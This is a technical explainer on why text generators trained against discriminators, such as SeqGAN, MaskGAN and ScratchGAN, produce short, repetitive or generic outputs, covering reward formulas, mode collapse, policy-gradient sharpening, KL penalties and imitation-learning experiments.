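# Short, repetitive and generic outputs from text generators trained against discriminators

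## How a discriminator trains a text generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn from each other's outputs. The generator produces samples, such as images or sentences. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability that a sample came from a reference collection and not from the generator. The generator learns to produce samples that receive a high estimate. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method and tested it on small images. A language GAN applies it to text, with human writing as the reference collection. Most work on language GANs dates from 2016 to 2020. Today's large language models learned to write fluently by other means, but some researchers have recently returned to training language models against discriminators.

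Language GANs often produced poor text. Some sentences were very short or broke off, as in "The minister told reporters that" (an invented example). The film reviews printed in *MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) also stop mid-sentence, but their length was fixed at 40 words, so the breaks show nothing about what the generator had learned. Other outputs were repetitive. Under bad training settings, the same system wrote "It is a very funny film that is very funny". Others were so generic that they would fit almost any context. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017), one version of a dialogue system trained on film subtitles replied "i don't think so" to the line "maybe his eyes were too big for his stomach".

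### One round of SeqGAN

Many later language GANs adapted the procedure from *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). The generator is a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time and outputs a probability for every possible next word. The discriminator reads a whole sentence and outputs a number D between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a human wrote the sentence.

Before adversarial training, the generator goes through likelihood training, which adjusts it to give high probability to each next word of human sentences. During this stage it always continues a human prefix, but in use it has to continue its own words, and small errors can accumulate along the sentence. Adversarial training is attractive because it scores sentences the generator itself writes, but it still needs the likelihood stage. When Yu and colleagues cut that stage to 20 passes over the data,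 far short of convergence, adversarial training improved the generator only slowly and unstably. A nearly random generator gets a low score for almost everything it writes, so the scores don't distinguish better choices from worse ones.

The researchers next sample sentences from the pretrained generator and train the discriminator to separate them from human ones. Then the alternation begins. In each round the generator samples a sentence, every word in it receives a reward that depends on D, and an update raises the probability of well-rewarded words. After one or more such updates the researchers draw fresh sentences from the changed generator, mix them with an equal number of human sentences, and train the discriminator again to minimise

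$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of human sentences and $q$ that of the generator's. The first term is small when D is high on human text, the second when D is low on generated text.

The balance between generator and discriminator updates matters a good deal. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times for each discriminator update, training progressed quickly at first, but then the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Training was stable when they updated the generator briefly and retrained the discriminator immediately afterward.

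On short texts, the procedure gave better results than likelihood training alone. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged 60 twenty-character poems, 20 each from SeqGAN, a generator trained only on likelihood, and human poets. They took 54% of SeqGAN's poems for human work, compared with 42% of the likelihood-trained generator's and 60% of the real poems. SeqGAN fixed the length of its outputs in advance, so its generator could not gain reward by stopping early.

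### Why sampled words block the gradient

An image generator can learn from the discriminator more directly than a text generator can. Its pixel values are smooth functions of its parameters, so calculus gives the direction in which to move each parameter to raise D, for example by making a pixel slightly brighter or darker. This doesn't work for text because words are discrete. Suppose the generator gives "film" a probability of 0.6 and "movie" 0.4, and a random draw picks "film". If a small change to the parameters raises the probability of "film" to 0.61, the draw will almost always return the same word, and D will not change. The generator also can't adjust the word itself slightly, as it could a pixel, because the vocabulary has no continuous range of words around "film".

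Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, listed three ways around the obstacle: a policy gradient called REINFORCE, a smooth approximation to the random draw, and a generator that outputs continuous word vectors for later decoding into words. SeqGAN takes the policy gradient, which needs the value of D but not its derivative. The generator's parameters move in the direction

$$\sum_{t} Q(y_1\ldots y_{t-1},\,y_t)\;\nabla\log G(y_t\mid y_1\ldots y_{t-1}),$$

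averaged over sampled sentences. Here $G$ is the probability that the generator gave to the word $y_t$ after the words before it, and $Q$ is the reward credited to that choice. Every sampled word gets a push in proportion to its reward. In SeqGAN all the pushes are upward, since D is never negative, but probabilities must add up to one, so on average the words with larger rewards gain at the expense of the rest. Li and colleagues subtract a baseline, which is a prediction of the reward, so that a word that does worse than expected loses probability outright. The subtraction makes the updates less noisy and leaves their average direction unchanged.

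The discriminator scores finished sentences, but the update needs a reward for each word. SeqGAN estimates these rewards with rollouts. From the prefix "the film was", the generator samples several completions, the discriminator scores each one, and the average score becomes the reward for "was". If four completions score 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the reward is 0.4. The last word of a sentence needs no rollout, so its reward is the discriminator's score D for that sentence.

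Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with giving a whole reply a single reward. In their example, a person answers "what's your name" with "I am John" and the machine answers "I don't know". A low reward for the machine's reply penalizes "I" as much as "know", though "I" was a good start. To reward words separately, they used rollouts, completing each prefix of the reply five times. A 20-word reply therefore required 100 extra sentences. They also trained a discriminator on unfinished replies, which was faster but less accurate, and rollouts worked better when training time was not a constraint. Fedus and colleagues avoided rollouts by having the discriminator score every word in its context.

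Training is fragile even with word-level rewards. When Li and colleagues trained on the discriminator's reward alone, the generator's ability to predict human text collapsed within a few hours. They argued that a low reward marks a sentence as bad without indicating what a good one looks like, and that random sampling almost never produces a good one. They therefore followed each adversarial update with an ordinary likelihood update on a human reply.

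### What the score measures

For any fixed generator there is a best possible discriminator, and Goodfellow and colleagues derived its form. For a sentence $x$ that people write with probability $p(x)$ and the generator with probability $q(x)$, the discriminator's training objective amounts to maximising $p(x)\log D+q(x)\log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

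Suppose that "I don't know" makes up 2 in every 1,000 human replies and 6 in every 1,000 of the generator's. The optimal discriminator's score for that reply is then $D^*=0.002/(0.002+0.006)=0.25$. If the generator used the reply as often as people do, the score would be 0.5.

The ideal score compares how often people and the generator write a sentence, and doesn't measure its quality. A dull sentence scores well if people write it more often than the generator does, and even a good sentence scores badly once the generator overuses it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game's only optimum is a generator that matches the human distribution exactly, with D equal to one half everywhere. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Neither assumption holds in practice, and the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning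 and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists cycling and mode collapse among the ways real training departs from the theory.

A real discriminator also has to estimate the ratio from a limited sample. Almost every long sentence is unique, so the network cannot count occurrences and relies on features that tend to separate the two collections. Some of these features may be shortcuts, which raise an output's learned score without making the text better.

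### Four ways to turn the score into a reward

Researchers have used D itself and several functions of it as the reward. The table lists each reward and its value, using natural logarithms, for a sentence that the generator overuses, as in the example above (D = 0.25), and for one that it uses as often as people do (D = 0.5).

| Reward | Sign | At D = 0.25 | At D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | always positive | 0.25 | 0.50 |
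| $\log D$ | always negative | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | always positive | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | either | −1.10 | 0 |

SeqGAN and the dialogue system of Li and colleagues use D as the reward. MaskGAN uses log D, with one value per word. The remaining two forms are common in adversarial imitation learning, where a discriminator rewards a simulated robot or other agent for acting like an expert. With an optimal discriminator, the last form equals $\log(p/q)$, the log of the ratio of human frequency to generator frequency. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) treats rewards in general as functions of this quantity.

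All four forms of the reward rise with D, so they rank finished sentences in the same order, but they space the rewards differently. Two bad sentences with D = 0.001 and D = 0.01 get nearly equal rewards under −log(1−D), 0.001 and 0.010, but get −6.9 and −4.6 under log D. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended log D because −log(1−D) is almost flat early in training, when the discriminator confidently rejects everything, and so gives the generator little to learn from. D itself is just as flat near zero, which may be part of why SeqGAN depends so heavily on its likelihood stage.

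The sign of the reward also matters when rewards are summed over the steps of an output whose length can vary. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, using simulated agents, that always-positive rewards favour continuing and always-negative rewards favour stopping.

### Mode collapse, reward models and the KL penalty

Mode collapse happens when the generator concentrates on a small part of the variety in the reference text. In *Texygen*, a benchmark for text generators, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) describe the extreme case as a generator that produces a single sample or a few very similar ones. Goodfellow considers complete collapse rare and partial collapse common. In text, partial collapse can mean that the same few phrases recur in otherwise different sentences.

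Large language models usually learn from a different kind of score, which comes from a reward model, a network that rates a language model's answer to a prompt. Developers typically show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the network to give the preferred answer the higher rating. Often a language model wrote both answers, so the network learns what people prefer rather than how to tell human text from machine text.

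Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model in place of the discriminator. Developers start with a language model already trained by maximum likelihood, collect human comparisons of answers, fit the reward model to them, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. This last step commonly uses a policy gradient method from the same family as SeqGAN's.

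The KL penalty is a cost for moving away from the probabilities of a fixed starting model. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the language model receives

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's rating, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start costs about 2.3β, and the average cost over all answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that gives the penalty its name. SeqGAN has no counterpart, since its pretrained generator serves only as a starting point.

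A language GAN keeps retraining its discriminator on the generator's latest outputs, while standard RLHF trains the reward model first and keeps it fixed while training the language model. In the earlier example, if the generator doubles its use of "I don't know" from 6 to 12 replies in 1,000, a discriminator retrained to its optimum lowers that reply's score from 0.25 to about 0.14. A fixed reward model gives an answer the same rating however often it appears, so only the KL penalty discourages overuse. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that a generator trained too long without updating the discriminator may collapse onto a few outputs, and experiments that freeze the discriminator deliberately create this situation.

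## Why a generator concentrates on a few safe outputs

Against a frozen discriminator, the generator's average reward is a weighted average of fixed numbers,

$$\sum_x q(x)\,R(x),$$

where $q(x)$ is the share of the generator's outputs that are text $x$ and $R(x)$ is the reward for that text. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number only when all the weight sits there. So the best generator against a frozen discriminator writes the highest-scoring text every time. If several texts tie, any mixture of them earns the same, and the objective gives no reason to keep more than one. All four reward formulas in the previous section rise with D, so they all lead to the same text. A dialogue system has a separate best reply for each prompt, which means it can collapse within every prompt and still vary between prompts.

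*Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) proved this for images and other continuous data, after several earlier papers had stated it without proof. The proof assumes that the score varies continuously and that the data lie in a closed, bounded region, so that a highest-scoring point exists. These assumptions are unnecessary for text, because there are only finitely many sentences of up to, say, 40 words.

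GAN theory predicts a generator that matches the human distribution because it assumes the discriminator responds optimally to each candidate generator. If the order is reversed and the generator responds optimally to a given discriminator, it produces a single output. Alternating gradient updates impose neither order, and Goodfellow wrote that researchers hope for the first result and often get something like the second. The two results can have the same game value. Barnett points out that a discriminator that outputs one half for everything gives exactly the value of the ideal solution, −log 4, even when the generator produces only one output.

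### What refitting changes

Now suppose that researchers retrain the discriminator to its optimum after every small change in the generator. The score is then $D=p/(p+q)$, so the average of the reward $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ over the generator's outputs is

$$\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\sum_x q(x)\log p(x)\;-\;\sum_x q(x)\log q(x).$$

The left side is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $p$. That divergence is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the average reward reaches its maximum, zero, only when the two distributions are equal.

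When the discriminator is refitted to the current generator $q$, the generator's average reward is $\sum_x q(x)\log p(x) - \sum_x q(x)\log q(x)$, where $p$ is the distribution of human text. The first sum is largest when the generator always writes the most common human text. The second term, with its minus sign, is the generator's entropy, which favours variety because it grows as the generator spreads its outputs more evenly. This entropy term disappears if the discriminator stays frozen at an earlier generator $q_0$. The average reward is then $\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q_0(x)}$, a weighted average of fixed numbers, so the best generator writes only the text with the largest ratio $p/q_0$.

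The reward D has the same optimum. With a refitted discriminator its average is

$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}=\frac12-\frac14\sum_x\frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is largest, at one half, when $q=p$. All of this assumes a generator that can reach $q=p$, and a generator that makes mistakes can't.

### A template and a harder reply

Suppose that people answer a prompt with a template such as "I'm not sure" 10% of the time and with specific replies the other 90%. The generator writes the template without error, but 4 in 9 of its attempts at a specific reply come out broken. People never write the broken replies, so an optimal discriminator scores them 0. The successful specific replies have the same distribution as people's specific replies, and the generator's reward is the discriminator's score, D.

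When the generator uses the template 10% of the time, as people do, the template scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.50. Successful specific replies make up 90% of human replies but only 50% of the generator's, so each scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.643. An attempt at a specific reply succeeds 5 times in 9 and scores zero otherwise, so attempts average 0.357. The table gives these scores for other template shares, with the discriminator refitted each time.

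| Template share | Score of the template | Score of a successful specific reply | Average for an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.618 | 0.344 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| 17.2% | 0.368 | 0.662 | 0.368 |
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.764 | 0.425 |
| 100% | 0.091 | 1.00 | 0.556 |

If the discriminator stays frozen at the 10% row, the template always scores 0.50, while an attempt at a specific reply scores 0.357 on average. Every update therefore favours the template, and its share goes to 100%. The template has the higher average because the generator can produce it reliably, even though a successful specific reply scores 0.643. A generator that never made mistakes could also collapse against some frozen discriminator, but onto whichever text scored highest there.

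With a perfectly refitted discriminator, the template's score falls as the generator uses it more. The template's share of outputs settles near 17%, where the template and an attempt both score 0.368. So even with perfect refitting, the generator uses the template 1.7 times as often as people do.

If a fraction $e$ of attempts is broken, an attempt at the 10% row earns $(1-e)/(2-e)$, which is below one half for any $e$ above zero. Against a frozen discriminator, a generator that breaks one reply in a hundred therefore still ends at 100% template, though more slowly. If the discriminator is refitted, the template's share instead settles at $0.01+0.09/(1-e)$, which is 11% when one attempt in ten is broken and approaches the human 10% as errors disappear.

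The reward $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ makes the generator more cautious than the reward $D$ does. If people write broken replies 1% of the time and good specific ones 89%, the generator ends up using the template in about 17% of its replies with $D$ as the reward and about 29% with the log ratio. The log ratio heavily penalises text that the generator writes far more often than people do, and broken replies are the clearest case. If people never write them, the penalty is infinite and the generator does best by using only the template.

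A KL penalty like the one in RLHF adds an entropy term even when the score is fixed. With the same frozen discriminator, the 4-in-9 error rate, and a starting model that uses the template 10% of the time, the template's share rises to about 32% under a penalty of strength β = 0.1 and to 66% under β = 0.05. The penalty limits the drift toward the template without removing it, and its effect depends on the size of β relative to the gap between the rewards.

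It is unclear how much of the mode collapse in real GANs comes from the choice of reward. The log ratio corresponds to a divergence that, when a model can't fit all the data, favours covering some modes well over spreading probability into the gaps between them. Goodfellow attributed mode collapse in image GANs to the training procedure, though researchers had once blamed a similar preference. He gave two reasons. GANs trained to approximate likelihood training, which has the opposite preference, still produced few modes. GANs also tended to produce fewer modes than their networks could represent, while the divergence favours as many as the network can represent.

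### One text at a time

In the standard setup, the discriminator scores each text separately, so, as Goodfellow notes, each sample's reward is independent of the others. A single "I'm not sure" looks the same whether the generator wrote it once or a thousand times, and people write it too. Overuse affects the score only after the discriminator is retrained, and until then the generator can repeat the text at full reward.

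A discriminator that reads several outputs together has much stronger evidence than one that reads them one at a time. In the example, a generator that always writes the template gets a refitted score of 0.091 for each reply, because roughly one in eleven template replies in a balanced training set is human. If the discriminator reads five independent replies at once, only one human group in 100,000 would be all templates, and the group's score falls to about 0.00001.

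Minibatch features, which Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016, apply this idea to images. With them, the discriminator measures how close an image is to other generated images and to real ones, so it can detect an output that is unusually similar to the generator's other outputs. Goodfellow reported that they reduced mode collapse enough that wrong numbers of body parts and faulty perspective became the most obvious defects. This is good evidence that judging samples in isolation contributes to collapse in images, but it isn't direct evidence about text.

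In *Adversarial Sub-sequence for Text Generation* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues instead attributed mode collapse to sparse feedback, because the discriminator in most systems scored only whole sentences. They had it score the beginnings of sentences as well. The simplified version they implemented scored the full text and an opening of average sentence length. They reported significant improvements to three existing systems, including SeqGAN. Better benchmark results don't establish that sparse feedback had caused the collapse, and a discriminator that scores openings still reads one text at a time. Chen and colleagues also mention an earlier method that targets repetition directly by scoring novel sentences above ones the generator keeps producing.

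### Moving from one mode to another

The 17% in the template example depends on the generator taking small steps. If the generator instead trains to its best response before each refit, it goes from the 10% row to 100% template. The refitted discriminator then gives the template 0.091 and an attempt 0.556, so the generator drops to 0% template. After the next refit, the template scores 1.00 and an attempt 0.344, and the generator returns to 100%. It keeps switching between 0% and 100% and never comes near 17%.

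With two templates, the generator can move between them without learning the specific replies. If people use each template 10% of the time and the generator has collapsed onto the first, the refitted discriminator scores the first template 0.091 and the second, which the generator never writes, 1.00. An attempt at a specific reply averages 0.556 because it often comes out broken. The generator moves to the second template, the next refit lowers that template's score, and the first scores highest again. The outputs change during training, but their variety at any one moment stays low.

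Goodfellow illustrates the pattern with an experiment by Metz and colleagues (2016), whose data formed several clusters of points in a plane. The generator produced one cluster at a time, moving to another as the discriminator learned to reject the current one, and never covered them all at once. The MaskGAN researchers saw a text generator move between common phrases, though that case is less controlled. Some researchers keep older generator samples in the discriminator's training data so that an abandoned mode doesn't regain its high score.

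Small steps don't always prevent cycling. Goodfellow gives a game in which one player chooses a number $x$ to make the product $xy$ small and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The game has an equilibrium where both numbers are zero. But if the players start elsewhere and both follow their gradients at once, even in infinitely small steps, $x$ decreases at the rate $y$ while $y$ increases at the rate $x$, so the pair $(x,y)$ circles zero forever. The template share in the example settles because the discriminator returns to its optimum after every small step, but in practice researchers can run only a few discriminator updates per step.

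Metz and colleagues also tested a remedy that follows from this explanation. In their unrolled GANs, the generator's update takes into account how the discriminator would change over its next few training steps, which makes producing a single output a poor choice. Unrolling ten steps or fewer noticeably reduced the loss of modes, and the generator covered all the clusters in the plane. This supports the view that collapse comes partly from treating the discriminator as fixed during the generator's update. The remedy needs gradients that run through the discriminator back to the generator, which sampled words don't provide. As of 2016, nobody had scaled it up to large image collections.

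### Sampling favours what is already frequent

Policy gradient can concentrate a generator's outputs even when every word earns the same reward. Suppose that in some context the generator gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and either word earns a reward of 1. The update raises the drawn word's score in proportion to how improbable the word was. Drawing the frequent word widens the gap between the network's scores for the two words by 0.2 units, and drawing the rare word narrows it by 1.8. These changes cancel on average, since 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 1.8. But a generator seldom draws more than a few words in any one context, and a single draw favours the frequent word nine times out of ten. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from the reward would make all these updates zero.

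Sampling also slows the discovery of better words. The average push on a word equals its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. A word with probability 0.001 and a reward 0.5 above average gets a push of 0.0005. A word with probability 0.2 and a reward only 0.05 above average gets a push of 0.01, which is twenty times as large.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, first simulated the last layer of a translation system, which chooses one of 30,715 word pieces. They took 10,000 starting distributions from a trained translation model and applied a single policy gradient update to each. In one version, every word piece earned the same reward of 1. The average entropy still fell from 2.9 to 2.85, and an update was far more likely to raise the combined probability of the ten most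 likely word pieces than to lower it.

In the other version, the correct word piece received a reward of 2, the ten that were most likely at the start received 1, and the rest received nothing. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 within 100,000 updates, so the simulated generator almost always chose the same word piece, often the wrong one. The correct word piece became the most likely within that time only if it started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability barely changed even after a million updates.

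Choshen and colleagues trained a full German–English translation system with a policy gradient. The reward was BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference. Entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and BLEU on held-out text rose from 30.31 to 30.73. With a constant reward of 1, BLEU rose to 30.72. They concluded that some of the gains credited to reinforcement learning may come from sharpening the distribution rather than from the reward. Subtracting a baseline that brought the expected reward to zero stopped the system from learning, which they took as a further sign that the reward contributed little.

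They didn't train against a discriminator, but their simulated rewards were on a scale similar to a discriminator's score. They argued that the results probably extend to other text generation, where the vocabulary is also large and a few words hold most of the probability.

*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) disputed the conclusion about the reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suspected that Choshen and colleagues had found so little effect because they trained and rewarded the system on the same kind of text, where it had little left to learn. In their own version of that setting, the gains were also small, at most about 0.5 BLEU with a standard search for the best translation. They then used policy gradient to adapt a system trained on one collection of German–English text to a different collection. The table shows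 BLEU when the system picks the most likely word at each step, and the relative increase in that word's average probability.

| Training on the new collection | BLEU | Rise in the likeliest word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.74 | – |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 19.74 | 115% |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 22.34 | 89% |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward minus running average | 24.31 | 95% |
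| Likelihood training on reference translations | 28.25 | 25% |

The constant reward sharpened the distribution the most and brought no gain. It lowered the average probability of the correct words by 0.123, while the BLEU reward raised it by 0.095 and the baseline raised it by 0.103. At a lower learning rate, the constant reward gained only 0.09 BLEU. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that correct words could rise from low ranks, especially when the system sampled more widely or used a baseline. These findings contradict the stronger claim that the reward hardly matters, at least where the generator has something new to learn.

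Every policy gradient variant in the adaptation experiments sharpened the output distribution, and subtracting a baseline improved the translations without reducing the sharpening. Some sharpening is expected, since a system gives the right word more probability as it learns. But likelihood training on reference translations produced the best translations with little more than a quarter of the sharpening of any policy gradient variant in the table. More exploratory sampling reduced the increase in sharpness to 79%, but it also lowered translation quality, with BLEU falling to 21.26. Subtracting a baseline is therefore a sensible precaution for a generator trained on a discriminator's always-positive score, but these experiments give no evidence that it makes outputs more varied.

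## Short and truncated outputs

The template in the previous section scored well with the discriminator because the generator could write it without mistakes. A short sentence can score well for a similar reason, since it has fewer places for a mistake and gives the discriminator less evidence. The generator has a separate incentive to stop early when it receives a reward for every word and those rewards are negative.

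### Evidence adds up over words

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. An optimal discriminator compares the generator's product with the human one, so its log-odds that a machine wrote the sentence are a sum with one term per word:

$$\log\frac{1-D^*(x)}{D^*(x)}=\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\sum_t\log\frac{q(y_t\mid y_1\ldots y_{t-1})}{p(y_t\mid y_1\ldots y_{t-1})}.$$

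Each word in a sentence, including the end-of-sentence mark, contributes a term equal to the log of the ratio between the generator's probability for that word and its probability in human writing, given the words before it. Averaged over the words the generator might choose at a given point, this term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is positive unless the generator matches human writers at that point. Long sentences from an imperfect generator are therefore easier to recognise as generated, on average, than short ones.

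If a generator is about 10% more likely than a person to choose each word it writes, each word adds 0.1 to the log-likelihood ratio. A single word is weak evidence that the text is generated, but after $n$ words the discriminator's score is $D=1/(1+e^{0.1n})$. The score is 0.38 for a sentence of 5 words, 0.12 for 20 words and 0.02 for 40, so the reward log D falls from −0.97 to −2.13 and then −4.02. The other reward formulas also rank the five-word sentence first.

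How far the generator shifts towards short sentences depends on what the discriminator learns about length. Suppose that people write five-word replies 10% of the time and twenty-word replies 90% of the time, and that the generator starts with the same shares. Against a frozen discriminator, five-word replies always score 0.38 and twenty-word replies 0.12, so the generator ends up writing only five-word replies. If researchers refit the discriminator after every small step, it also treats the overuse of short replies as evidence of machine writing. The share of five-word replies then settles at about 33%, where both lengths score 0.15. Above that share, five-word replies score lower than twenty-word replies. At 40%, for example, they score 0.13 and twenty-word replies 0.17. For a better generator, where each word adds only 0.01 to the log-odds that a reply is machine-written, the share would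 settle at 11%.

By this argument, the generator should learn to write short but complete sentences. People almost never end a message at "The minister told reporters that". If they stop there once in a million times and the generator does so once in a hundred, the end mark alone adds 9.2 to the log-odds that the text is generated, as much as 92 ordinary words at 0.1 each. So a broken-off sentence helps the generator only if the discriminator hasn't learned to recognise a missing ending.

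### The sign of a reward for every word

SeqGAN credits each word with an estimate of one final score, so the number of words doesn't change how many rewards a sentence collects. Other systems, including MaskGAN, give each word its own reward and train the generator to maximise the sum. MaskGAN's reward is log D. The table shows the sum for a discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every word and so cannot tell human text from machine text.

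| Reward per word | Total for 5 words | Total for 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| $\log D$ | −3.47 | −13.86 |
| $D$ | 2.5 | 10 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 3.47 | 13.86 |
| $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | 0 | 0 |

When D = 0.5, a reward of log D adds −0.69 for each extra word, so the generator does best by stopping at once, while −log(1−D) adds 0.69, so it does best by never stopping. Neither result depends on the quality of the text. Subtracting a baseline from the summed reward doesn't help, because it leaves the average update unchanged. Adding a constant to each word's reward does help. For example, adding 0.69 to log D makes the reward zero at D = 0.5.

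Discounting later rewards weakens the effect. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) does this in ScratchGAN, which was trained without a likelihood stage. The best version for news sentences used a discount of 0.23, so a reward one word later counted 23% as much, and a reward two words later about 5%. If a generator with log D as its reward writes 15 more words before the end mark, its total reward falls by 10.4 without a discount and by only 0.21 with this one. But with such a strong discount, the generator learns little about how a word affects the rest of the sentence.

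ScratchGAN's reward for each word is 2D − 1, which is zero at D = 0.5 and negative when the discriminator rates the word as more likely machine-written than human-written, as it usually does early in training. At D = 0.1, the reward is −0.8 per word. Kostrikov and colleagues noted the same problem with the reward log(D/(1−D)) in imitation learning. The discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained agent from the expert, and the agent often learns to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

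### Tests on simulated agents

Imitation learning is a cleaner test than text because researchers can see directly whether an agent finished its task or just stopped. The agent usually receives no reward after an episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues used a small example to show how this interacts with the reward −log(1−D), where D is the discriminator's score. An expert goes from A to B and then to the goal, while the agent goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. An optimal discriminator scores the step from A to B at 0.5, the last step at two thirds, and the step back, which the expert never takes, at zero. With a discount of 0.99, the total reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour.

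They then trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot whose episode ends when it falls into a bad pose, and fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input. The agent saw no demonstrations and got the same positive reward at every step. It still reached about a third of the expert's performance and beat an agent that learned by directly copying the expert's actions. Survival is a large part of the Hopper task, so even a constant reward for continuing gave the agent useful guidance.

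The same positive reward at every step hurt performance on tasks that reward speed. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. With −log(1−D) as the reward, the arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. It learned quickly with the full method of Kostrikov and colleagues, in which the discriminator also scores the state after the episode ends, so that ending has a learned value instead of an automatic zero.

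Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested negative rewards in small grid worlds. In some of them, the agent could end the episode without doing the task. In one world, the agent has to walk to a goal square, and only reaching it ends the episode. In another, it has to open the red one of four doors, but opening any door ends the episode. In a third, it has to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

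| Reward per step | Goal square | Red door of four | Red door, then blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log D$, with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 38% | 0% |
| $\log D$, trained discriminator | 100% | 93% | 83% |
| $-\log(1-D)$, trained discriminator | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, trained discriminator | 100% | 97% | 91% |

With the discriminator's output D fixed at 0.5 and log D as the reward, the agent learned to end the episode as fast as possible. This solved the task with one exit, but in the task with four doors the agent went to the nearest door, which was sometimes red, and in the last world it never opened the doors in the right order. With −log(1−D) as the reward, agents in every world kept going until the time limit.

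The world with four doors resembles text more closely than the world with one exit, because a sentence can end after any word and most of those endings are wrong. But training the discriminator corrected most of the bias. Agents rewarded with log D succeeded in 93% and 83% of runs, a difference of only about two and five runs out of 60 from agents rewarded with log(D/(1−D)). The sign of the reward dominates when the discriminator carries little information, but matters much less when the discriminator can tell a proper ending from an improper one. Learning a value for the ending didn't fully solve the problem. Jena and colleagues' own version of that method opened the red door only 26% of the time, which they attributed to its failure to distinguish one way of ending from another.

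### Who decided where the text ended

Both incentives require a generator that can choose when to stop, and the generators in several well-known language GANs could not. SeqGAN's outputs had a fixed length, although Yu and colleagues noted that their discriminator could have handled texts of varying length. MaskGAN would have been the better test because its reward, log D, favors stopping early. But its generator fills blanks in an existing passage, so the output has as many words as the input. On newspaper text, the end-of-sentence mark is treated as an ordinary word, and writing it doesn't end the output. In one sample that Fedus and colleagues printed, the generator closes a sentence with "in its retail business", writes the end mark and then starts the next sentence with "a", where the passage ends.

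Dialogue systems let the generator end its own replies. But Li and colleagues removed short replies from their training data, so their system is a poor test of whether adversarial training shortens text.

Researchers fixed the length partly because long texts were hard to train on. In *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017) observed that published results on text GANs covered only samples of fewer than about 20 words. They blamed the discriminator's single score, which arrives only after the last word. Chen and colleagues later blamed the same sparse feedback for mode collapse. Longer texts also give the discriminator more evidence that they are generated, which lowers their scores. If a 40-word text scores about 0.02, the reward D is close to zero for nearly everything the generator writes, and the differences in reward between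 better and worse texts are small too.

LeakGAN, a system by Guo and colleagues, gives the generator the discriminator's internal description of the text so far at every word, as well as the score. One part of the generator uses this description to set a direction for the next few words. LeakGAN also replaces the raw rewards with values based on rank within a batch, so that the best text gets a reward near one and the worst a reward near zero, however low the scores are. Guo and colleagues tested it on synthetic text, where a randomly initialised network takes the place of the human author and researchers can compute exactly how probable each output is. LeakGAN did much better than earlier systems at lengths of both 20 and 40. Ranking solves the problem of tiny rewards, but it keeps the order of the scores, so it wouldn't remove an advantage for short texts in a batch of mixed lengths.

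A length curriculum trains the generator on short outputs first and raises the length in stages. Fedus and colleagues describe one for MaskGAN that adds a word each time training converges. *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training* (Press, Bar and colleagues, 2017) starts with single characters and works up to 32, about six words. Its generator passes probabilities over characters to the discriminator, so gradients can flow from the discriminator to the generator without a policy gradient.

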